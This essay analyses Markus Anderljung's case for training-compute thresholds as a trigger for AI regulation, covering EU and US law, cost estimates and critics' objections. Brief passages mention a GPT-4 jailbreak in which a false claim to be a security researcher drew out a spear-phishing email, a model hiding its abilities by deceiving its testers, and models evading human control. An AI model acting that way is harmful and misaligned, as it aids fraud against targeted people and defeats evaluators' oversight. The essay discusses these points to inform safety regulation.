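# Markus Anderljung on training-compute thresholds as a trigger for AI regulation

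## The two compute thresholds and Anderljung's part in the debate

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have set compute thresholds, which impose legal duties on a developer that uses more than a given amount of training compute on a model. A US executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and the EU's AI Act of 2024 set it at 10^25. The US order has been revoked, but California has since written the same number into state law. The EU threshold is in force, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore the resulting duties.

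Markus Anderljung, Director of Policy and Research at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, is among those who argued for such thresholds. According to GovAI's biography, *Markus Anderljung*, he previously advised on Britain's approach to regulating AI while on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office as a Senior AI Policy Specialist, and later helped write the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a Vice-Chair of the drafting process. The Commission released the voluntary code in July 2025 (Euronews, 2025). The White House and EU legislators set the numbers in the law, though a 2023 paper led by Anderljung had already used 10^26.

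### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. It is the total number of operations used in training, which people often confuse with a chip's speed, the number of operations it performs per second. Heim and Koessler, who both worked at GovAI with Anderljung, illustrate the difference in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which he did not co-write. Their example is an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips, all running at their theoretical maximum.

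For a standard language model nobody needs to watch the chips, because the size of the model and the amount of text are enough for an estimate. The model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training tunes. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). It then works backward to find out how each parameter should change, and that costs about four more. Hence the usual formula:

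training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B is the largest model that Meta described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta trained the model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25. That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little under two-fifths of the American one.

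The formula works well for Llama 3.1 405B because it is a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. Many other models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a fraction of the parameters are active for any one token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows the usual practice of counting only the active parameters for such models. A model with the same 405 billion parameters, trained on the same text but with only a tenth of its parameters active at a time, would take about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below both thresholds.

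A developer can also calculate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. In one of their examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s to train a small language model. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed 50% utilisation, that gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

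The harder problem is deciding which operations belong in the total. There is no agreed standard, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, and most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general data. EU law reaches further. It counts the cumulative compute that goes into a model's capabilities before release, including later fine-tuning. The European Commission has had to draw some fine distinctions to make this workable:

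- Compute spent generating private synthetic training data counts, even for samples that the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 go into the total.
- Compute spent on safety testing, or on failed experiments that only taught the researchers something, does not count.
- When a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one ("distillation"), the compute that went into training the larger model does not count either.

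Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that fine-tuning compute should not be counted at all. They wrote that it usually added about 1% to the pre-training total, and at most about 14% in the large-model cases they knew of. Other companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep re-measuring its compute. The point about re-measuring still seems right, but a developer that now uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning after pre-training could not rely on the 2024 percentages.

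The Commission allows an error margin of 30%, so a company could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took slightly more than 10^25. The estimate can therefore determine whether a model close to the threshold counts as crossing it. These details make no difference for a model several times above the threshold, like Llama 3.1 405B.

### The American line: 10^26

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, whose text appears in the Federal Register (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful "dual-use foundation models". The companies had to tell the government about:

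- current and planned training runs, and how they were protecting them against intruders;
- who held the model's weights (the file of trained parameters) and how they were securing it;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of the model, including any tests of whether it made biological weapons easier to obtain.

These were reporting duties. Nothing in that part of the order made a company wait for permission before training or releasing a model.

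The order left it to the Commerce Secretary to define which models companies had to report and to keep that definition up to date. Until the Secretary did so, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The order also required companies to report any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that speed, running at its theoretical peak, would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

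President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, which ended the federal reporting duty. California had already tried to put a compute threshold into state law with SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. A narrower successor, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold but adds a test of company size. Anyone who has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer", and some provisions apply to all frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Most of the duties apply only to those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The duties centre on written safety frameworks and reports of serious safety incidents. The count is cumulative, as in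 Europe, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that it includes later fine-tuning and other modifications. California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply, according to the California Legislature's text of *SB 53*.

### The European line: 10^25

The AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a first sign that a model belongs to this class, provided that it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The American threshold for biological models is the same number, but the match has no legal meaning. The 10^25 threshold is for the subset of general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose developers have heavier duties.

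A model belongs to that higher class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's text of *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still contains that number after the latest amendments to the Act. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and whether it should is now in dispute.

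A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies allocate computing power before a big training run starts, the Commission expects them to estimate their usage beforehand. A company whose estimate is above the threshold therefore has to notify the Commission before it has a model to test. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company must keep monitoring its usage, since later training can push the total over. In the notification, the company gives the compute figure to two significant digits and explains how it arrived at that figure.

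Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, the company can contest the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the company, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Citing safeguards will not work, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still carries the risk those safeguards are meant to manage. The more promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission judges this at the time of notification and expects the standard to rise, so a developer who in late 2026 trained a model with the compute and abilities of Llama 3.1 405B would have a much better case than Meta would have had in 2024, when the Llama model performed about as well as GPT-4.

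The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as one with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Its guidance lists relevant evidence, including evaluations of the model's capabilities, the number of users and the model's access to tools. A company that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and must give new reasons. In EU law, the threshold therefore determines which companies must notify the Commission and who has to prove what, but the Commission can depart from it in either direction.

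Article 55 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the developer of a model in the higher class to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Open-source developers of these models lose some of their exemptions. Companies may rely on the Code of Practice, which Anderljung worked on as a Vice-Chair, to show that they comply. The code sets out what a company can do to meet its duties. The Act, not the code, determines which models have those duties, and the Commission's guidelines help in interpreting the Act.

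The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the EU market before that date into compliance. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties only on 2 August 2026, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its AI Office can now demand information and access to models, order a company to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

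The Commission says in its explanation of its enforcement powers that it still prefers to begin with technical talks. But on 24 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

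### What it costs to cross each line

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of training a model at each threshold. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at 40% of a peak of about 2,000 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one chip performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 35 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. He multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which gave about $104 million for 10^26 operations and $10 million for 10^25. Under the same assumptions, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost roughly $40 million.

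These estimates cover chip rental for one training run and leave out salaries and earlier experiments. Clark also based them on the chip's speed for 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format. At 16-bit precision the same chip is about half as fast, which doubles the estimates to around $210 million and $21 million. The Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a company that trains in the 8-bit format reaches the legal threshold for about half the money. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 quotes supporters of the bill, who wrote that companies above 10^26 were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training their most advanced models. This is in line with the higher estimate for that threshold.

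The tenfold difference in price affects which companies each law covers. Clark thought in 2024 that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run but that many had spent more than $10 million, and he predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it had planned. The Commission, in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), still put the number of companies developing models with systemic risk at "a handful", but said this could change. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow from 10^25 to 10^26 in about twenty months.

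## Why Anderljung proposed compute as a first filter

Anderljung's case for a compute threshold is mostly about timing. He wanted regulators to look at the most capable models before release, and preferably before training. At that point there is no model to test, and the developer's planned compute is one of the few relevant facts available.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) give the fullest version of the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper published that July. Some of its 24 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and not every author endorsed every claim. A long interview Anderljung gave the same month to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that runs a podcast, is a better source for his own views. He mostly summarised the paper, but warned that he would also say things his co-authors would disagree with.

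The white paper concerns "frontier AI models", meaning highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. Examples include helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon and evading human control. Anderljung and his co-authors did not think any model of 2023 had reached that point, but they thought regulators should assume that the next generation might.

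### Why oversight has to begin early

Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. As they add compute and data, a language model's average error in predicting the next word falls smoothly, but its ability at a particular task can jump. In the interview, Anderljung gave the example of multiplying three-digit numbers, which models failed at until, at some larger scale, they fairly suddenly succeeded. People also discover abilities after release. For example, it took users a while to notice that models solve many problems better when told to reason step by step.

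Some researchers had argued that the sudden jumps were a "mirage", because gradual improvement looks abrupt when a test gives credit only for an exactly right answer. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter (a self-driving car either crashes or it doesn't), and that nobody knows in advance which smoother measure would predict them. This reply seems good enough for a regulator, because public safety depends on whether anyone predicted the ability, however smooth the curve looks afterwards.

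Safeguards on a released model are also unreliable. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours about a colleague who got GPT-4 to suggest a "spear phishing" email (a fraudulent message tailored to one person) aimed at a politician. The colleague did this by telling the model he was a cybersecurity researcher. A real researcher might have good reason to make the same request, and the model could not distinguish between the two cases.

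Finally, models spread. In 2023 the most advanced ones cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Developers sometimes publish the weights, and thieves can steal them. Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for access, but within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Competitors also catch up. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it.

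Anderljung worried most about these problems occurring together. A company might train a model, add safeguards and release it. Someone might then find a dangerous ability that the company had missed, after copies of the weights had spread too widely to recall. Rules about how hospitals or police forces use AI would not help much, because the people most likely to exploit the ability are criminals and hostile governments. Even a check at release could come too late, because someone could steal the model before then and companies use their models internally first.

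The argument is strongest for models with public or badly protected weights. Anderljung acknowledged that a company can still restrict or withdraw a model it offers only through its own servers. But a regulator that waits to see how a company releases its model can no longer influence that decision.

### A test that works before the model exists

Anderljung and colleagues wanted a definition that developers could use to determine whether a planned model falls under the rules before building it. Capability tests can't be used this early because they require a finished or partly trained model. Developers can know the training inputs sooner, and in the interview Anderljung named compute, data and algorithms as factors to look at. For compute, he gave a figure of at least 10^26 FLOP.

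Appendix A of the white paper lists several advantages of a compute threshold. It is simple and objective, at least once someone has decided which operations to count. Developers know the number in advance, because they plan the compute for large training runs carefully for technical and financial reasons. Compute also correlates with the breadth and depth of a model's capabilities, from which the authors inferred that it probably correlates with dangerous capabilities too. Researchers had plenty of data on the first correlation, but nobody could yet check the second, since by the authors' account no broadly capable model had sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

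The remaining advantage of compute as a filter is that it is expensive, so a developer that uses a lot of it can probably afford to comply, whether or not its model is dangerous. The authors put the cost of 10^26 FLOP at close to $100 million or more in compute alone, in line with Clark's estimate the following year. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of the white paper on GovAI's website, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected the rules to reach only a handful of well-resourced companies and to place few or no burdens on anyone else.

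In the interview, Anderljung also argued that if frontier models need a lot of compute, governments can require cloud providers to check their largest customers, and so find developers who are trying to avoid the rules. GovAI took a similar position in its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, a submission to the White House science office. It recommended that developers report training runs above a threshold and that compute providers verify who is buying very large amounts.

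### Two uses of 10^26

The white paper first mentions 10^26 FLOP in a footnote, as an estimate of more compute than any model to date had used in training. According to Stanford HAI's *Decoding the White House AI Executive Order’s Achievements*, the white paper put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the proposed number was almost five times as large. The authors did not derive it from the compute at which a particular dangerous ability appears, and they had no dangerous models to derive it from.

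In Appendix A, Anderljung and his co-authors raised the option of treating any foundation model (a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) as potentially dangerous if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP. They also suggested an initial blanket exemption for models trained with less, so that universities and small companies would know for certain that the rules did not apply to them.

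If the rule only exempted models below 10^26, a regulator could still apply further tests above that number before deciding that a model needs attention, whereas if it only presumed that models above 10^26 were dangerous, the regulator could still pursue a smaller model that looked worrying for other reasons. EU law sets a lower threshold but has the second structure, because the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

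The exemption also needs better evidence behind it than the presumption of danger does. If the threshold is too high, the exemption lets a dangerous model through unassessed, whereas a threshold that is too low puts harmless models through an assessment they did not need, which is a temporary waste of money. The exemption becomes harder to defend as developers learn to do more with less compute.

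Anderljung and colleagues wrote that they "do not have a definite recommendation" on how to identify potentially dangerous models in advance, and that "any definition will likely be overinclusive". They wanted regulators to refine the scope of regulation over time using features other than compute, because good data and new algorithms can also produce state-of-the-art performance.

The authors disagreed about how to define frontier AI. The paper defines it by potential danger, which keeps the rules close to their purpose but means someone must estimate the danger before deciding whether the rules apply. Some authors would have preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, for example by using more training compute than any model already in use. Compute would matter even more under this definition, since exceeding the previous maximum would be enough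 to bring a model under the rules.

### The alternative: compare each model with a safe one

Anderljung and his co-authors also considered regulating only models more capable than those already shown to be safe. If model A has no dangerous capabilities, then a model that should perform worse than A probably has none either and does not need to be regulated. The advantage over a fixed threshold is that the boundary moves up each time a more capable model turns out to be safe, so the set of regulated models shrinks.

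It is hard to apply when someone has to decide, before training, whether model B will be "worse" than model A. Suppose A took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and passed its tests, and a developer now plans B with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a better dataset and a more efficient algorithm. B uses less compute, the only measure that is easy to read, yet it may be more capable, or capable in different ways. A regulator would have to separate trivial differences from ones that increase risk, using information that companies regard as highly sensitive and that outsiders would struggle to interpret. The authors concluded that this was "far from straightforward".

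It is also hard to show that A was safe to begin with. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that evaluators cannot test a model exhaustively. They can only try hard to make it do something dangerous, and become more confident that it is safe each time they fail. He compared this to Karl Popper's view that scientists test theories by trying to refute them.

The proposal kept the idea as a limit on how fast developers may scale up, again measured in compute. The white paper suggests that safety standards could forbid large jumps, defined as a multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe and adjusted for more efficient algorithms. In the interview, Anderljung called this kind of rule the ideal version of gradual scaling.

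### What happens above the threshold

Exceeding the threshold would oblige the developer to find out whether the model is dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers test for dangerous capabilities during training and immediately afterwards, and also test how reliably they can control the model. They wanted the assessment to be comparative. For example, if instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, the developer would assess how much easier the model makes it to build one.

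Outside experts would then examine the model and the developer's assessment. They would need enough time, money and access to do it properly, because a shallow audit can create false confidence. Anderljung said in the interview that OpenAI had used about 50 outside testers over six months for GPT-4. He thought this was pretty good, but expected it to be "woefully inadequate" for more capable systems.

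The results would decide what the developer could do with the model. The white paper gives an example of how this might work:

| Result of the assessment | Example of such a model | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | No extra restrictions under frontier AI rules |
| No severe risk found, but significant uncertainty | An assistant that synthesises scientific literature as well as a human but has no new insights | Limits on passing the weights to high-risk parties, and careful monitoring, perhaps for a year |
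| Some severe risks, but also safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict pathogens that escape them | Release with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users |
| Severe risks that the developer cannot confidently reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it |

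This table does not take compute into account. Of two models each trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, one could end up in the top row and the other in the bottom row, and the threshold would have served its purpose in both cases by prompting someone to examine the model.

After release, the developer would keep watching how people use and modify the model. Anderljung and his co-authors suggested repeating a lighter version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update. They also wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly, which is impossible once the weights are public.

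The approach therefore depends heavily on the evaluations, which were immature in 2023. Anderljung said that a model capable of deceiving its testers would leave them "in a very tough spot", since it would have a reason to hide what it can do. He hoped that methods for checking whether models do what people intend would improve as fast as the capability tests.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Anderljung, Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett considered compute a very imperfect proxy for risk. They wanted regulators to use it only as an initial filter, with capability thresholds as the main trigger for further measures. A capability threshold is an ability that calls for a response once a model has it, whereas a risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, such as a maximum probability of a disaster of a given size. This position is more definite than the one from 2023, which treated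 a compute threshold as one option among several and left its exact role open.

### The licence he wanted

The white paper discusses three ways of making companies comply: voluntary certification, a regulator that punishes violations, and a licence companies must obtain beforehand. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They worried that requiring licences for the systems of 2023 could burden developers more than the risk justified.

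Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that he felt "pretty confident" about the overall regime of safety standards, government visibility and enforcement, while other authors were a little less certain. He guessed that the ideal version would include licensing. He most favoured requiring a company to have one licence to be a frontier developer and another to release each frontier model. It would probably also need one to train a new model, though he was less sure about that. He compared this to the approval a manufacturer needs before putting a new aircraft into service, and noted that developers were releasing fewer than a dozen frontier systems a year.

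Anderljung would have introduced the regime that day if given the chance. But if he could have been certain of getting it either immediately or a year later, he thought he might wait, because better evaluations would by then allow the rules to specify what companies must test for. Standards written too early can be hard to change.

Another concern was regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Anderljung thought this was a real problem but an overstated one, and he recommended open rule-making and waiting periods for staff who move between companies and the regulator. The concern is stronger because AI companies were involved in the white paper, and in the GovAI summary Anderljung and colleagues called readers' suspicion of the industry co-authors "healthy". The white paper also acknowledges that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold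 licences. An exemption for small developers reduces their costs but does not help a new company that wants to compete at the frontier.

Lawmakers have since adopted compute thresholds without the licences. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing of AI models (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, 2026).

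### Did the executive order take its number from the paper?

The white paper came out nearly four months before Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which used the same figure of 10^26. Scholars at Stanford HAI noticed the match, but added that the White House did not explain in the order how it chose its values. It is plausible that the paper influenced the order, given the timing and how few proposals contained a specific number. But 10^26 is the first power of ten above the estimated compute of GPT-4, so officials who wanted a threshold just beyond existing models could easily have arrived at it themselves. No known statement by Anderljung or the White House confirms or rules out the paper's influence.

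In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a January article for the website Lawfare, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) called for strong oversight, transparent reporting requirements and effective risk management for the most advanced systems. Anderljung commented most clearly on the order's use of compute in June 2024, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, where he and two co-authors praised both the order and the AI Act for using compute mainly as an initial filter. But the order only partly matched his 2023 proposal, because its reporting rules did not make a model's release depend on the test results.

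## The objection that compute is a poor proxy for risk, and his replies

Anderljung and his critics agree that training compute is an imperfect measure of danger, but they disagree about how much this matters when regulators use compute only to choose which models to examine.

### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who in 2024 led the non-profit research division of the AI company Cohere, co-authored the 2023 white paper with Anderljung and others. A year later she published a long critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker 2024), in which she concluded that thresholds in their current form were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She had invited comments from people with a range of views and thanked Anderljung for his.

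Much of Hooker's evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models by their average score on a set of tests. In about two years, the best score for a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77%, and more and more of the larger models scored below the best small one. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has over 22 times as many parameters. She put this down to better data, fine-tuning and other techniques that add little or no training compute.

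These comparisons use parameters, but the legal thresholds are set in operations. Falcon's developer trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the usual formula, that is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama, so Falcon used about five times the compute, though it has about 22 times the parameters. Falcon still performed worse, which supports Hooker. But both models are below 10^25 FLOP, so the example shows that compute ranks models badly in a range that neither threshold covers. Llama 3 8B was also beating an older model, not the best of its day, so the example doesn't show a small model reaching a new ability first.

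Hooker's biological examples are more relevant because they concern the executive order's separate 10^23 threshold for biological models. Training xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, took about six times that much compute, and Hooker saw no clear sign that it was riskier than earlier models. Galactica-120B can also work with biological sequences, but the threshold probably didn't apply to it because most of its training data was not biological. A developer could deliberately avoid the threshold in the same way by keeping biological data below half of the total.

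Hooker's more basic complaint is that nobody can say which abilities will appear at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Even the "scaling laws" that researchers use to predict a model's average error are often based on fewer than 100 models. Performance on some skills, such as writing code, has followed a fairly regular curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but on others it is erratic. She noted that neither the White House nor the EU had justified its threshold.

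Anderljung used the same uncertainty as a reason to examine large models before release, whereas Hooker concluded that no particular number has scientific support. Both can be right, because a regulator can have good reason to look at the largest models without having good reason to set the threshold at 10^26 rather than 3 × 10^25.

Anderljung is not known to have published a reply to Hooker's essay, but he has given his view in posts on X, which the analytics site LunarCrush copied. In January 2024 he called compute a "useful starting point" and one of the better proxies for capability, and said thresholds would need refining. In September 2024, two months after the essay, he wrote that a British regime should at least initially focus on the most powerful systems as measured by training compute, and refine this with other metrics over time.

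His former GovAI colleagues Heim and Koessler did answer Hooker directly. They agreed that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. They thought her essay lacked nuance about the purpose of a threshold, which is to select models for testing. EU law already uses a threshold this way when it requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks, whether or not the platforms turn out to be harmful.

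Judging models by their actual capabilities still requires deciding which ones to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece from late 2024, points out that testing every new model would mean thousands of expensive evaluations, mostly of models that foreseeably pose no danger. Many start-ups could not afford them.

A filter of the kind Anderljung wants is a good answer to the complaint about large but harmless models. Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, asked on a podcast what would happen if curing cancer took a model of size 10^26, according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024). Under such a filter, the developer would test that model and release it if it was safe.

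This reply is much weaker when a dangerous model falls below the threshold. Nobody has to test that model, so the regulator can't learn of the mistake through the filter. The European Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only partly, because much of the relevant evidence, such as the number of users, appears after release, and Anderljung wanted regulators to act before then.

How much this matters depends on where new dangers are likely to appear first. Transformer's writer observed that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, and Hooker's leaderboard examples are compatible with that. The filter therefore seems adequate for new abilities in general-purpose models, but not for specialised biological models. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure that a threshold makes sense for the latter, since such models need about a hundredth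 of the compute and depend more on data quality.

Some harms have little to do with frontier models. Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, told ABC News that widely used products could do harm without triggering California's proposed scrutiny. Heim and Koessler would address bias, privacy and copyright through other rules that apply regardless of compute.

### The same ability for less compute

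Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, argued in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that thresholds give developers one more reason to use less compute. Compute is a cost, so developers would try to use less of it even without regulation. Banks, by contrast, generally want to grow even though US law regulates them according to their size. As an example, Ball cited an open model from Cohere that, by his account, outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with roughly an eighteenth of the parameters.

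Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three every year. An ability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP will then need only 10^25 after

log(10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

and 10^24 after 4.2 years. Threefold is an assumption, and the result is fairly sensitive to it. If the requirement only halves each year, the first tenfold fall takes 3.3 years, and if it falls fivefold, 1.4 years.

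Chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If this estimate and the threefold assumption both hold, an ability that first took $70 million of compute would cost about $3.5 million after 2.1 years and $175,000 after 4.2, which a university department could afford.

Ball concluded that regulators would have two bad options. They could keep raising the threshold to match the frontier, in which case only the largest companies would be covered while smaller ones soon reached the same abilities unregulated. He saw little value in this, because the largest companies already took safety seriously and tested their models. Or they could leave the threshold at 10^26, and as compute got cheaper much of the industry would end up under government oversight. (He has since proposed a different trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025),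 in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large developers instead of particular models.)

Anderljung had conceded the objection's main premise the year before. When 80,000 Hours asked how long his proposed regime would remain useful as compute got cheaper, he added that the amount of compute needed for any particular model would also keep falling, and called this "a big challenge". He said the answer depended on whether a model's absolute or relative performance matters.

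Some harms depend on a model's absolute level of capability. If a model can help someone make a new biological weapon, it matters little that somebody else has a better model. Other harms depend on how the attacker's model compares with the best ones available for defence. Anderljung imagined a world in which GPT-7 had been built into the economy, and guessed that people could use it to defend against much of what others might attempt with GPT-4. On this view, the rules create a gap between the tightly controlled models at the frontier and the older ones that anybody can use, which gives society time to prepare for the older ones.

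Anderljung compared the situation to crossing a minefield. The frontier developers walk in front, and regulation should make them find the mines before they step on one. Other people follow, so someone has to flag each mine, for instance by prohibiting models that have a particular dangerous ability. He did not expect the flags to be enough, because some developers would build such models covertly and compute would keep getting cheaper. Society would therefore also have to disarm some of the mines by becoming able to live with abilities that used to be dangerous.

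This gives him an answer to Ball's first option. A threshold that rises with the frontier applies to only a few companies, but they are the most likely to encounter a new danger first, and what they learn is useful for dealing with everyone behind them. Anderljung was also unwilling to rely on the companies' good intentions, because he expected competition to make self-regulation insufficient.

The size of the leading models' advantage is also encouraging, at least for harms where relative performance matters. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will be about 18 times bigger by the time an existing ability takes a tenth of the compute to achieve, and they will benefit from the better methods too. In 2023 Anderljung guessed that openly available models were about two years behind the best ones.

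For biological weapons, the reply supports a compute threshold only as a temporary measure. Two years of warning are valuable if governments use them to build defences, but a threshold can't make them do so. Once a model with the dangerous ability can be trained with less compute than the threshold, the threshold no longer stops anyone from training one. Heim and Koessler responded to a related worry, that companies would deliberately stay under the threshold. They argued that a developer who cuts compute without improving its methods ends up with a weaker model. That seems right, but a developer who does improve its methods could still train a dangerous model below the threshold, and the regulator would miss it.

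Anderljung seems to accept this limit. In May 2024 he wrote on X that as development costs fall, risk management that focuses solely on controlling capabilities and their spread "becomes infeasible". He was announcing a paper he had co-written on how society could avoid, defend against and remedy harmful uses of AI. His full position therefore depends on measures that no threshold can replace, and the case for a threshold is that it helps people decide where to start.

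### Abilities that the training total misses

*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), which the research group Epoch AI wrote with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, explains why adjusting the threshold every so often is probably no longer sufficient. Adjustments would be enough if the only change were steady progress in pre-training, which made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers now also get large improvements from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training rewards its successes. An operation used for reinforcement learning can add far more ability than one used for pre-training.

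Two early "reasoning models", which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, illustrate how large the effect can be:

| Reasoning model | Starting model | Extra training compute, as a share of pre-training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-high | Probably GPT-4o | Probably under 10% | GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 48% | 77% |
| OpenAI o1-high | Probably GPT-4o | Probably under 10% | MATH Level 5 | 50% | 95% |
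| DeepSeek R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3 | About 20% | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 10% | 71% |

The figures for o1-high are partly guesswork, because OpenAI did not publish its compute or confirm which model it started from. The DeepSeek figures are easier to check. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding 20% for reinforcement learning brings R1-Zero to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than half the EU threshold, even though EU law counts reinforcement learning, and a twenty-fifth of the American one.

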